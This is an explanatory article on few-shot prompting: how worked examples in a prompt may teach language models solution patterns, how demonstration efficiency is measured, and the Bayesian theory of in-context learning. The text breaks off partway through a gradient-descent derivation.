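# How many worked examples few-shot prompting needs, and whether language models learn solution patterns from them

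## What worked examples in a prompt are, and what a model could take from them

Few-shot prompting is a way of using a language model in which the user writes a few solved problems into the prompt, ahead of the problem that still needs an answer. A language model is a program trained to continue text, and it continues this text too. If the method works, the continuation is the missing solution. A short prompt of this kind, in full, could look like this:

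> Problem: A baker packs rolls in bags of 6. She fills 4 bags and has 3 rolls left over. How many rolls did she bake?
>
> Solution: The bags hold 4 × 6 = 24 rolls. Adding the 3 left over gives 24 + 3 = 27. The answer is 27.
>
> Problem: A school hires vans that seat 8 pupils. The pupils fill 5 vans, and 2 more go by car. How many pupils are travelling?
>
> Solution: The vans hold 5 × 8 = 40 pupils. Adding the 2 in the car gives 40 + 2 = 42. The answer is 42.
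>
> Problem: A gardener plants tulips in rows of 9. She plants 7 rows and has 5 bulbs left over. How many bulbs did she buy?
>
> Solution:

Each solved problem is called a demonstration, shot, exemplar or worked example. The number of demonstrations is written as k, so here k = 2. Removing the baker and school problems would leave only the tulip problem, making this a zero-shot prompt (k = 0). Zero-shot prompts usually include an instruction in plain words to make up for the missing examples. Both demonstrations above are chain-of-thought demonstrations because they include the working. An answer-only version would go straight to "The answer is 27."

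Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, settled much of this vocabulary when they presented GPT-3, the model that made the method known. They call the effect in-context learning: the content of the prompt changes the model's behaviour while the model itself stays the same. "The same" has an exact sense here. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training sets. Fine-tuning, the older way of fitting a model to a task, continues the training on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, and the weights change. Few-shot prompting leaves them alone. Write θ for the weights, x for a problem and y for its solution, and the model computes

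P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x; θ),

the probability of each possible solution given k solved pairs and the new problem. The same θ serves every task and every k, and the effect of the demonstrations ends with the prompt.

Brown and colleagues wrote in a footnote that their terms, including "in-context learning", leave open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or only recognises a pattern from its training.

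### What the same prompt can convey

The tulip prompt contains several kinds of information. Its layout shows where a solution starts and how it should end. The two answers are whole numbers, which narrows the set of possible answers. In a prompt about film reviews, that set might be just "positive" and "negative". The problems are short stories about things in equal groups, which shows what kind of input to expect. Together, these features indicate that the user wants school arithmetic problems solved, rather than, say, more stories written. The demonstrations also contain a procedure, which is to multiply the group size by the number of groups and then add whatever is left over.

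A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab gives a similar list (inputs, outputs, format, and the mapping from inputs to outputs) and treats each item as evidence that helps a model locate a task it met in training. On that view, a model that already does arithmetic hardly needs to be shown the procedure. This makes a rise in scores hard to interpret. Suppose a model can solve the tulip problem unaided but writes "sixty-eight", and the marking program accepts only "68". Two demonstrations with answers in digits would correct its score without teaching it any arithmetic. Brown and colleagues note that a person asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash may likewise not know what the table should contain until they see an example.

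### How people carry a solution from one problem to another

Psychologists have long studied how people apply the procedure from a solved problem to a new one, which they call analogy. The central theory is Dedre Gentner's structure mapping. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) distinguishes the attributes of single objects ("the sun is yellow") from relations between objects ("the planet revolves around the sun"). To carry knowledge from a familiar situation, the base or source, to a less familiar one, the target, people match up the objects, drop their attributes and try to keep their relations. So 3:6::2:4 is no better an analogy than 3:6::200:400, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. When there are more relations than the target can use, people prefer those that form a connected system. In the comparison of the atom with the solar system, "more massive than" carries over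 from sun and planet to nucleus and electron because it is connected to attraction, distance and orbit, while "hotter than" is left out. According to Gentner (2025), researchers now generally agree on this core of the theory.

Gentner calls a match of attributes without relations a "mere appearance match". A question about how many bags a baker needs for 30 rolls looks much like the first demonstration above but calls for division. The tulip problem has no rolls, bags or bakers, yet it has the same relations as that demonstration.

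The best-known experiments use a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy both the tumour and the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they add up only at the tumour. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, first gave students a story about a general attacking a fortress. The roads to it are mined so that small groups can pass but the whole army would set off the mines, so the general splits the army and has the groups converge. Of 47 students who read this story and a remark that it might help, 76% proposed converging rays, counting partial versions. Of 50 students without a story, 8% did. A third group read almost the same solution text attached to a problem with a different structure, in which the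 general makes the same manoeuvre to stage an impressive parade, and 49% of them found the solution. The example also narrowed what people thought of. Of the students without a story, 28% suggested shielding or desensitising the healthy tissue, against 2% of those who had read about the attack.

Far fewer students solved the tumour problem when nobody told them the story might help. In a later experiment, students memorised the story along with two unrelated ones, as if for a memory test. When the instructions for the tumour problem mentioned that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 students solved it. Without that hint, 3 of 15 did, though both groups remembered the story equally well. When Gick and Holyoak left out the unrelated stories, 43% of students solved the problem without a hint, and the total rose to 76% after one.

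Whether people notice a useful analogy depends heavily on surface resemblance. *Analogy* (Holyoak, 2005) describes a study by Keane in which 88% of participants, facing the tumour problem, recalled a story about a surgeon and a brain tumour from some days before, while only 12% recalled the story of the general. Once the experimenter had pointed to the story, about 86% could use it in either case. *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) defines a feature as structural if it bears causally on reaching the goal, and as a surface feature if it does not. Whether the target is a fortress or a tumour is a surface feature because it makes no difference to the plan, but the number of ray machines is structural because the plan would fail in a hospital with only one.

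In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) tried to get students to learn a schema, the method without the story's details, from a single story. Neither having them summarise the story nor stating its principle for them worked. Two stories worked better. Students read about the general and about, for example, a fire chief whose men throw many buckets of water at a blaze from all sides, then wrote down what the stories had in common. The better their description, the more likely they were to solve the tumour problem.

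Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested whether students benefited from reading a second story or from comparing the two. Before any hint, 47% of students who compared two stories found the solution, against 16% of those who read the same two without comparing them. The rates were 16% and 25% with one relevant story and one unrelated one. The groups had only 19 or 20 members each, but Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) later called comparison during learning the best-established way to promote this kind of transfer. The benefit is also fragile. After half an hour and an unrelated questionnaire, the rate for students who had compared stories fell to 11%, about the same as for people who read no story. Using three stories, more pointed questions and a slightly reworded problem restored some of the benefit.

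These results are about people. In a prompt, unlike in the experiments, the demonstrations appear directly above the new problem in the same layout, which is closer to the condition with the hint. A model should therefore easily notice that they are relevant. Picking out the features that matter is still a problem, and giving the model many examples does not guarantee that it will compare them.

Language models do not necessarily match relations at all. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained very small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on invented facts about two sets of entities with the same web of relations. The networks first memorised the facts, then learned to chain two of them, and only later learned to pair an entity with its counterpart in the other set. They never learned the pairing when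 the data had too few kinds of relation, and bigger networks were not reliably better at it. Large pretrained models showed similar internal signs of analogy, so the ability exists, but training does not always produce it.

### Three accounts of what models do

One possible explanation is that models copy surface patterns such as wording, layout, length or labels, perhaps by finding the demonstration most like the new problem and reusing its answer or its sentences. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) gives an example with film reviews in which this fails. The new review is "I despise this show for its lack of originality", and the demonstration closest to it in wording begins "I adore this show" and is labelled "Positive". A model that copied the label of the closest demonstration would wrongly classify the new review as positive.

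Task recognition is a second possibility. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) defines it as identifying the task from the inputs and labels, without using how they are paired, and then applying what the model learned in training. Task learning means learning a new mapping from the pairs. Learning the solution form requires somewhat more, because the rule has to hold for problems of any wording or size, whereas a model could learn a mapping that works only for problems much like the demonstrations.

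The accounts predict different answers to the tulip problem (correct answer 68) when someone alters the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Copying surface patterns | Task recognition | Learning the solution form |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new problem mentions the 5 spare bulbs first, then the 7 rows of 9 | 44, from 7 × 5 + 9, with the numbers in their old places | 68 | 68 |
| The problem grows: a second field has 6 rows of 8 | 68, because the demonstrations stop after one product | 116, if the model could solve it with no demonstrations | 116, even if it could not |
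| The demonstrations have each other's answers | The answer beside the most similar demonstration | 68 | Nothing reliable, since no sensible rule fits |
| A new rule: every leftover counts three times, so the demonstrations answer 33 and 46 | No steady answer | 68 | 78 |
| More demonstrations | Gains whenever a closer match turns up | Gains stop once the task is clear | Gains until the examples pin down the rule |

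Each of these tests has a weakness. Success on a larger problem does not distinguish learning from recognition unless the tester also knows the model's score at k = 0. Failure is ambiguous too, because a model can have the right rule and make an arithmetic mistake. The invented rule does separate learning from recognition, because knowing ordinary arithmetic would not lead a model to 78. But it guards against copying only if the demonstrations give answers without working. If they spell out the tripling step, a model can put the new numbers into the old sentences and reach 78 without grasping the rule.

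Better tests compare rival answers within a single question. In *From Copying to Composition* (2026), each prompt uses a new made-up language with its own stems and endings, then asks for a word whose combination of endings appears in no demonstration. In one item, the rule gives glev-ek-dor, while copying the second ending of the closest example gives glev-ek-lu. The test scores both, along with two other candidates, so a wrong answer also indicates how the model reached it. To isolate task learning, *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* replaces meaningful labels with arbitrary symbols, reassigned for each prompt, and removes every description of the task, so only the example pairs show which symbol to use.

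All three accounts can be true, of different tasks or different models. The Stanford AI Lab post reports that random labels reduced performance only slightly on familiar benchmarks, but that GPT-3 learned an invented pairing of sports with animals from its examples. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* suggests why both can happen. Recognising a known mapping is easier than learning a new one, so the two should occur under different conditions. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning via Attention Head Analysis* (2025) traces recognition and learning to separate components within the same model. The recognition components matter most for classification with fixed labels, while the learning components matter most for open-ended text.

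Models differ as well. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, followed both abilities through training and found that they compete. Models in which they competed more strongly did worse at in-context learning.

Some cases also fall between recognition and learning, and no definition fully settles them. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) cites evidence from Li and colleagues that models can combine familiar task components into a task that is new to them. The tripled leftovers are an example, since multiplying, adding and tripling are all familiar and only their combination is new. This still counts as task learning, because the combination comes only from the demonstrations, but it requires much less of a model than learning a rule with unfamiliar parts.

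## How demonstration efficiency is measured

Demonstration efficiency has no standard measure. Some researchers report how many points a model gains from its demonstrations, some count the demonstrations it needs to reach a set score, and others fit a formula to all its results. These measures can rank the same two models differently.

All of the measures start from the learning curve. On a test of n questions,

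A(k) = (number of correct answers with k demonstrations in the prompt) / n.

*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) provides a curve for measuring demonstration efficiency. It tests seven models on arithmetic with civil time, the time that clocks and calendars show. Ordinary addition sometimes fails there. For example, on the night the clocks go forward, one minute after 1:59 a.m. is 3:00 a.m. The scores below are the percentages of answers that exactly match the answer key, on 500 questions that a language model wrote and people checked. The demonstrations give answers without working and are always of the same type as the new question, so solved date-line problems come before a date-line problem. The five models scored below are small open ones from around 2024, so their results don't show how well the best models of 2026 would do.

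| Model | k = 0, short prompt | k = 0, full instructions | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.2 | 13.2 | 41.0 | 41.2 | 51.8 |
| Phi-4 | 28.0 | 45.0 | 42.2 | 41.0 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 28.8 | 36.8 | 39.6 | 42.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.0 | 30.2 | 36.8 | 38.8 | 41.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 17.0 | 20.8 | 33.8 | 36.0 | 35.8 |

### Gain per demonstration

The simplest measure is the gain over zero-shot, G(k) = A(k) − A(0). Dividing a gain by the number of demonstrations that produced it gives the marginal gain, which between j and k demonstrations is

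M(j→k) = (A(k) − A(j)) / (k − j).

Qwen rises from 10.2% with no demonstrations to 41.0% with two, or 15.4 points per example. From two to eight it gains another 10.8 points, or 1.8 per example, but this gain is uneven. The third and fourth examples add only 0.1 points each, while the next four add about 2.7 each. The 15.4 is also an average, and without a score at k = 1, it is unclear whether the first example produced nearly all of the early gain.

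A more basic problem is that the 15.4 figure includes the effect of different instructions as well as the effect of the demonstrations. Qwen's 10.2% comes from a short prompt with minimal instructions, whereas every prompt with demonstrations began with a longer preamble that set out the permitted answer formats and the rules of civil time. Qwen scores 13.2% with that preamble and no demonstrations, so the two demonstrations added 27.8 points, or 13.9 each, and the preamble added the other 3.

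The correction is small for Qwen but reverses the result for Phi-4. Two demonstrations seem to raise Phi-4's score by 14.2 points over the short prompt, but they lower it by 2.8 points relative to the prompt with the same preamble. The paper marks Phi-4's score at k = 2 as a highly significant improvement, but that comparison uses the short prompt. Llama's 0.0% is not a usable baseline because the model mostly repeated the prompt instead of answering.

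A fair baseline differs from the few-shot prompt only in lacking the demonstrations. Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) followed this rule when testing video-generating models in *Video models are in-context learners*. Their prompt describes the task in the same words however many examples it includes, so they can credit any improvement to the examples.

Even a fairly measured gain combines several effects. The civil-time study also reports how many answers had an acceptable format, whether right or wrong. For Qwen with the full instructions, that share rose from 64.2% at k = 0 to 96.2% at k = 2. Accuracy among the well-formatted answers rose from about 21% to 43%. If the demonstrations had improved only the format, Qwen's overall accuracy would have reached roughly 20%, assuming its badly formatted answers were right as often as the others. Format would then explain about 7 of the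 28 points gained.

Answer format can also explain nearly all of the measured gain from examples. *VL-ICL Bench* (Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales, 2024) examined models that answer questions about images and write captions for them. On three common benchmarks, examples helped a little under the usual scoring. The gains almost vanished when a language model judged the answers by meaning, because the models had mainly learned each benchmark's preferred style, such as writing "Unanswerable" instead of "I don't know".

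### Demonstrations needed to reach a score

Another approach fixes the score and counts the demonstrations. A common version takes a share q of the model's best score and finds

k_q = the smallest k for which A(k) ≥ q × (highest A on the curve).

Qwen's best score is 51.8%. It reaches three quarters of that (38.9%) with two demonstrations, but it needs eight to reach four fifths (41.4%), because its score at k = 4 falls just short. Two more correct answers out of 500 at k = 4 would have changed the result from eight to four. The measure also depends on where testing stopped. If Qwen kept improving beyond eight examples, its best score would be higher and k_q could increase.

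Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, use a fixed target error instead. They define N(r) as the smallest number of demonstrations with which the expected error is at most r, and divide a learner's N(r) by that of the best learner available. They trained small transformers to infer a curve from noisy points and compared them with a statistical method that makes the best possible predictions for this task. When the target error was high, the transformers needed almost as few points as the optimal method, but when it was low, they often needed about 1.5 times as many. Real language tasks rarely have a known optimal method, so models have to be compared with other models.

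The same idea can put a price on a prompt. Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, fine-tuned a model in two ways. One used a generic output layer that chooses a label. The other rewrote each input as a fill-in-the-blank sentence, so that the model's own words served as labels. They trained both versions on growing amounts of data and compared the amounts needed for equal accuracy. If n_layer(a) and n_prompt(a) are the numbers of training examples that the two versions need to reach accuracy a, the average advantage of the prompt is

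(1 / (a₂ − a₁)) × ∫ [n_layer(a) − n_prompt(a)] da, from a₁ to a₂,

where a₁ and a₂ bound the range of accuracy that both curves cover. On a graph, this is the area between the two curves divided by the height of the band, which leaves a number of examples. The prompt was worth about 3,500 training examples on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and about 750 on a set of yes-or-no questions. On a test of word meanings it was worth minus 424, so it did harm.

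These are examples for fine-tuning, and their value does not carry over to demonstrations. The method could carry over if it were adjusted for curves that fall. Le Scao and Rush plotted the best score reached with a given amount of data or less, so their curves never fall. Few-shot curves often fall, so the same accuracy can occur at several values of k.

### Fitting a formula to the whole curve

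A fitted line uses every point on the curve. Hochlehnert and colleagues fit a power law to the error, the share or size of a model's mistakes:

error(k) = c × k^β, or log₂ error(k) = log₂ c + β × log₂ k.

The second form is a straight line, so linear regression of log error on log k gives the slope β. Each doubling of k changes the error by (2^β − 1) × 100%. The fit starts at k = 1 because zero has no logarithm. To check that the slope differs from zero, the researchers resample the test questions with replacement and refit the line 9,999 times. The spread of the resulting slopes shows how much the slope could vary by chance. On a task of scrambling an image's colours, the error of the video model Gemini Omni 1.1 fell by 5.9% per doubling, and the line explained 86% of the variation. Other researchers fit a Bayesian scaling law, which treats each demonstration as evidence about the task.

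A power law fitted to Qwen's errors of 59.0%, 58.8% and 48.2% gives an average fall in error of 9.6% each time the number of examples doubles. Three points are weak evidence for this trend, and the fit does not show that error barely changed between two and four examples.

In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, Jiang, Irvin and colleagues (2024) fit A(k) ≈ A(0) + b × log₁₀(k + 1), where A(k) is the score with k examples, and force the line through the zero-shot score, A(0). They report b, roughly the points a model gains each time the number of examples grows tenfold. VL-ICL Bench instead measures the area under the curve that lies above the zero-shot score, as a share of the whole area.

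### Gain per prompt token

Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and users usually pay by the token. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, write the length of a prompt as

L(k) ≈ L(instruction) + L(question) + k × L(demonstration).

Each demonstration adds the same average length, so the gain per added token is G(k) / (k × L(demonstration)). If a civil-time demonstration took 60 tokens, Qwen's first two would add about 23 points per 100 tokens and the next six about 3. The measure matters most for comparing demonstrations of different lengths. A chain-of-thought demonstration three times as long as an answer-only one must produce three times the gain to be equally efficient per token, so it can be clearly better per example and still be less efficient.

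The demonstrations also take up space in the prompt each time a new question is asked. Jiang and colleagues reduced the space used per question by putting up to 50 questions after one set of examples, with little loss of accuracy and sometimes a gain.

### Which examples, and in what order

So far A(k) has meant the score with one particular set of examples in one order. For any k there are many possible sets and orders, each with its own score, and a claim about the number of examples should concern their average. Nobody can compute that average in full, since 20 examples alone have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, estimate it by random sampling, for each model and task:

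1. Draw 20 examples at random from the training data and shuffle them.
2. Test the model with no examples, then with the first one, the first two, and so on up to all 20. Record the accuracy after each addition, on the same test questions (256 for most tasks).
3. Shuffle the same 20 examples again and repeat, until there are 20 orderings. Average the accuracy at each k.
4. Run the whole procedure five times, with 20 new examples each time, and average the five curves.

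This makes 100 orderings and roughly half a million prompts for one model on one task. Within an ordering, each step adds one example and keeps the earlier ones, so a jump between k = 6 and k = 7 comes from the seventh example and not from a fresh draw of all seven. The design also separates the effect of which examples are used from the effect of their order. At k = 1, shufflings differ only in which example comes first, while at k = 20 all the shufflings in a run contain the same examples in different orders.

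Schoch and Ji tested eight models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on eight tasks such as judging sentiment or spotting paraphrases. Averaged over orderings, accuracy rose mostly within the first eight examples and then flattened, which agrees with earlier advice to use about that many. Within individual orderings, accuracy kept rising and falling as far as 20 examples, and the best number of examples could be anywhere in that range. A single example could raise accuracy well above the zero-shot score or lower it well below, depending on which example it was. This happened with nearly all the models and tasks, although earlier work had suggested that one demonstration beats none even with a random label. The models date from 2021 to 2023, and newer ones may be steadier.

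For one model and task, Schoch and Ji picked the examples whose orderings had scored best on average. Prompts made from these examples gave steadier results than prompts made from random examples, but were less accurate when they had more than one example.

The civil-time study has one list of eight demonstrations, in a fixed order, for each of its 11 question types. Every question of a given type gets the first two, four or eight. Qwen's jump from 41.2% to 51.8% could therefore reflect the number of examples, or a few especially apt ones among the last four on the lists. Averaging over 11 lists reduces this problem but does not remove it. The paper's confidence intervals do not account for it, because they cover the choice of test questions and not the choice of demonstrations.

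### Class balance and noise

In classification tasks, changing the number of demonstrations can also change the mix of labels. Dwivedi and Soni sorted news articles into four categories with zero to eight demonstrations. One, two or three demonstrations cannot cover four categories, and five cannot cover them evenly. Llama 4 Scout's score, averaged over the categories, fell from 0.877 with no demonstrations to 0.695 with one. Missing categories cannot fully explain that drop, because the score was also 0.695 with eight demonstrations, which can be balanced. Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the classes balanced as they add demonstrations.

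When a test set has unbalanced classes, the measured benefit of examples depends on how the scores are averaged. In *Evaluating Few-Shot Temporal Reasoning of LLMs for Human Activity Prediction* (2026), accuracy rose from 45.4% with no examples to 52.8% with two, then stayed about level. Macro-recall is the share of cases the model gets right in each class, averaged with equal weight for each class. It fell from 26.4% to about 20% at ten examples. The examples helped the model predict common activities, but it got worse at finding rare ones.

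Each point on a curve is also uncertain because the test has a limited number of questions. For accuracy A on n questions, the 95% margin of error is about ±1.96 × √(A(1 − A) / n), or ±4.3 points for Qwen's 41.0% on 500 questions. A gain of 1.8 points from one more example is too small to detect with 500 questions. Because the questions are the same at each value of k, a test that counts only those whose result changed between two values is more sensitive. Qwen's rise from two to eight examples is significant by such a test, but Mistral's is not.

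Missing answers and errors in extracting answers can also distort a curve. In the civil-time study, GPT-5-nano's accuracy appears to fall from 76.6% with two examples to 67.8% with eight. However, the study counts missing answers as wrong, and the model returned only 478 answers with two examples and 412 with eight. Among the answers returned, accuracy rose from 80% to 82%. That rise is uncertain because the unanswered questions may have been harder, but the fall is at least as uncertain.

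### How models swap ranks

With these cautions in mind, the civil-time scores rank the five open models differently under each measure:

| Model | Score at k = 8 | Gain at k = 8 over short prompt | Gain at k = 8 over full instructions | Change in error per doubling, k = 2 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51.8 | +41.6 | +38.6 | −9.6% |
| Phi-4 | 46.4 | +18.4 | +1.4 | −3.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.2 | +42.2 | +13.4 | −4.4% |
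| Gemma-2-9B | 41.4 | +29.4 | +11.2 | −3.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.8 | +18.8 | +15.0 | −1.5% |

Llama has the largest gain over the short prompt, on which it failed completely, but the third-largest over the full instructions. Mistral has the second-largest gain over the full instructions but the flattest power-law fit, because nearly all its improvement came with the first two examples and the fit excludes k = 0. Phi-4 has the second-best score but gains almost nothing from its demonstrations.

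Jiang and colleagues' results for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro show similar reversals. On a task of finding tumours in tissue images, GPT-4o had the higher peak (90% against 83%) and a slightly larger gain over zero-shot (13 points against 12, a difference of one image in 100), but its slope b was only 1.0 against Gemini's 3.0. On a task of recognising pet breeds, GPT-4o's best score was 11 points above zero-shot, but its slope was negative. Its accuracy often dropped with the first examples and recovered only with many more, and the slope takes those low scores into account while the peak does not. Peaks also tend to overstate a model's accuracy, because the highest of several noisy scores is likely to be a lucky one.

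The gap between gain and performance was widest in identifying animals in camera-trap photographs. Examples raised GPT-4o's score by 30 points and Gemini's by 7, but GPT-4o's best score, 59.3%, was still slightly below the 59.6% that Gemini reached with no examples. Gemini would be the better choice for the task, although GPT-4o would look like the far better learner, partly because it started so much lower.

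## Theory: how many examples it should take to pick out a rule

Several theories try to derive how many demonstrations a model needs, since a learning curve does not explain why it needs two for one task and fifty for another. The most developed theory treats demonstrations as evidence about which task the prompt contains.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from how a model learns during training. Most documents keep to one subject and format, which they call the document's concept. A Wikipedia biography, for instance, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far, and a prompt with demonstrations calls for the same inference. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the most probable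 concept is one in which nationalities follow names, so the model completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". The probability of an answer is an average over all concepts:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt).

More demonstrations should concentrate the last factor on the right concept.

### Each demonstration multiplies the odds

Suppose that only two rules could explain the demonstrations, the right one R and a wrong one W. Their prior odds, P(R) / P(W), reflect how common each was in the training text. If the demonstrations d₁ to dₖ are independent of each other once the rule is fixed, Bayes' theorem gives

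P(R | d₁…dₖ) / P(W | d₁…dₖ) = P(R) / P(W) × P(d₁ | R) / P(d₁ | W) × … × P(dₖ | R) / P(dₖ | W).

Each demonstration multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that demonstration is under R than under W. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With r for the average log-likelihood ratio per demonstration,

log odds after k demonstrations = log prior odds + k × r,

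and solving for k gives the number of demonstrations that reaches any chosen odds:

k = (log target odds − log prior odds) / r.

Suppose the odds start at 1000 to 1 against the right rule, and each demonstration multiplies the odds for that rule by 10. In base-10 logarithms, the prior odds are −3 and each demonstration adds r = 1, so three demonstrations make the odds even. Five make them 100 to 1 in favour, a probability of about 99%.

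| k | Odds for the right rule | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 2 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 5 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The probability hardly moves at first, jumps between the second and fourth demonstrations, and then levels off. The strength of each demonstration matters more than the prior. If the odds started at a million to one against, reaching even odds would take six demonstrations and reaching 99% would take eight. But if the odds started at 1000 to 1 against and each demonstration favoured the right rule by only 2 to 1, reaching even odds would take 10 demonstrations and reaching 99% would take 17.

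Joining demonstrations in a prompt also adds noise. In a real biography an occupation comes after the nationality, but in the prompt another person's name comes next, and a model trained on biographies assigns that a low probability. The Stanford AI Lab post calls the text within each demonstration signal and these unnatural joins noise. Xie and colleagues prove that a model's error falls to the lowest possible level as k grows, provided that the evidence in each demonstration against every wrong concept outweighs the noise from the joins. Longer demonstrations make this easier because their inputs also carry evidence. The theorem covers only the limit as k goes to infinity, so it does not give a k for any particular prompt.

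"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" tests its theory by training small networks on GINC, a small artificial dataset in which five concepts generate all the text. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations, which went up to 64, and with their length. When all the training text came from a single concept, adding demonstrations did not improve accuracy.

The logarithm of the prior also appears in results for much larger sets of tasks. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, reports an error bound of log(N) / τ for a mixture of N components and a context of length τ. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, show that for a continuous range of tasks, the average distance between the true task and the tasks a Bayesian learner still considers plausible falls roughly as log(1 / prior) /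 k. This is much slower than the tenfold gains in the table, because a continuous range always contains wrong tasks very close to the right one.

### Demonstrations that fit two rules

The baker and school problems in the first section's prompt both give the group size first, then the number of groups, then the leftovers. Two rules therefore produce the right answers. The deep rule is to multiply the group size by the number of groups and add the leftovers. The shallow rule is to multiply the first two numbers in the text and add the third. A demonstration with the numbers in this order is equally probable under both rules, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the log of that ratio is 0. If the odds start at 1000 to 1 against the deep rule, they are still 1000 to 1 after a hundred such demonstrations.

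Suppose the baker's problem instead gives the 3 leftover rolls first, then the 4 bags of 6. The deep rule still gives 27, but the shallow one gives 3 × 4 + 6 = 18. Assume that each rule produces its own answer 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% over all other answers. A demonstration with the answer 27 then favours the deep rule by at least 99 to 1. Two such demonstrations raise the deep rule's probability from 0.1% to about 91%, and three raise it to 99.9%. If only one demonstration in ten has its numbers in a different order, a prompt needs about ten times as many demonstrations for the same result. The number of demonstrations is therefore misleading unless one also knows which rival rules they exclude.

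Xie and colleagues also prove that concepts the demonstrations cannot separate cause only a small error, because such concepts produce similar outputs. But they assume that the test problem comes from the same source as the demonstrations. Their result does not apply when the numbers in the test problem appear in a new order, which is when the shallow rule fails.

### A scaling law built from the odds

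The odds formula describes a model's belief in a rule, which nobody can observe directly. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived from it a formula for something measurable, the probability p(k) that a model gives to the correct answer after k demonstrations:

p(k) = [ρ⁺ (P⁺)^(Kk+1) + ρ⁻ (P⁻)^(Kk+1)] / [ρ⁺ (P⁺)^(Kk) + ρ⁻ (P⁻)^(Kk)].

Here ρ⁺ is the prior probability of the right task and ρ⁻ that of the alternatives. P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities of a correct answer under the right task and under the alternatives. The efficiency coefficient K lets a demonstration count as more or less than one Bayesian update. The expression is an average of P⁺ and P⁻, weighted by how probable each task is after k demonstrations. With the prior from the table, P⁺ = 0.9, P⁻ = 0.09 and K = 1, the formula gives 0.09 with no demonstrations, 0.50 with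 three and 0.89 with five. If K were 0.5, reaching the same values would take twice as many demonstrations.

Arora and colleagues trained networks with the same design as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on GINC text. Only those with at least three layers learned from demonstrations. The researchers then fitted the law to the learning curves, along with three formulas not based on a theory of inference: a power law, a bounded power law that levels off at both ends, and a logistic curve. They measured each formula's typical error as a share of the average probability.

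| Formula | Error when fitted to the whole curve | Error on the rest of the curve when fitted to the first 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Bounded power law | 2.7% | 11.4% |
| Logistic | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| Bayesian law | 2.8% | 4.9% |

All four describe a complete curve about equally well. The Bayesian law was best at predicting a curve from its beginning, for networks of every depth. Given the first 10% of the curve, however, the power law predicted better for the three deepest networks, and given half the curve, the differences were negligible.

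The early lead also depends on a simplification. The full law has a separate probability for every pair of tasks, and Arora and colleagues set some of these equal to reduce their number. Grouping them differently raised the error from 4.9% to 6.0%, about the same as the power law's, and keeping them all separate raised it to 18.2%. The fitted values are better evidence for the Bayesian reading. The priors were roughly equal for the five concepts, as in the training data, and K was larger when demonstrations were longer.

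The Bayesian law had no advantage on real models. Arora and colleagues tested seven Gemma and Llama models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, on CREAK, a set of true-or-false statements that call for common sense, and LogiQA, a multiple-choice test of logical reading. The Bayesian law fitted slightly worse than the other three formulas on CREAK for every model. On LogiQA, the four formulas' errors were within a quarter of a percentage point of each other. They conclude that the results are compatible with Bayesian inference but do not prove that models perform it.

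The derivation also treats all demonstrations as identical, so the law gives the same prediction for a prompt with ten varied problems as for one with the same problem repeated ten times, unless the fitted K differs.

### Running a learning algorithm over the prompt

A rival account holds that transformers fit a new function to the demonstrations, much as a statistics program would, rather than choosing among known tasks. *When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main evidence. Garg and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of inputs and outputs from randomly chosen functions. The transformers learned to predict new linear functions, decision trees and small neural networks from examples, about as well as methods designed for each. Akyürek and colleagues found behaviour resembling standard learning algorithms. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that one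 attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from earlier text, can carry out a step of gradient descent, and that ordinary training can arrive at the same weights.

The algebra shows why this is possible. Let each output be y = w·x, where x is a list of d numbers and w a list of d unknown weights. Gradient descent improves a guess for w by small steps that reduce the squared error. Starting from w = 0, one step of size η gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a new input x is

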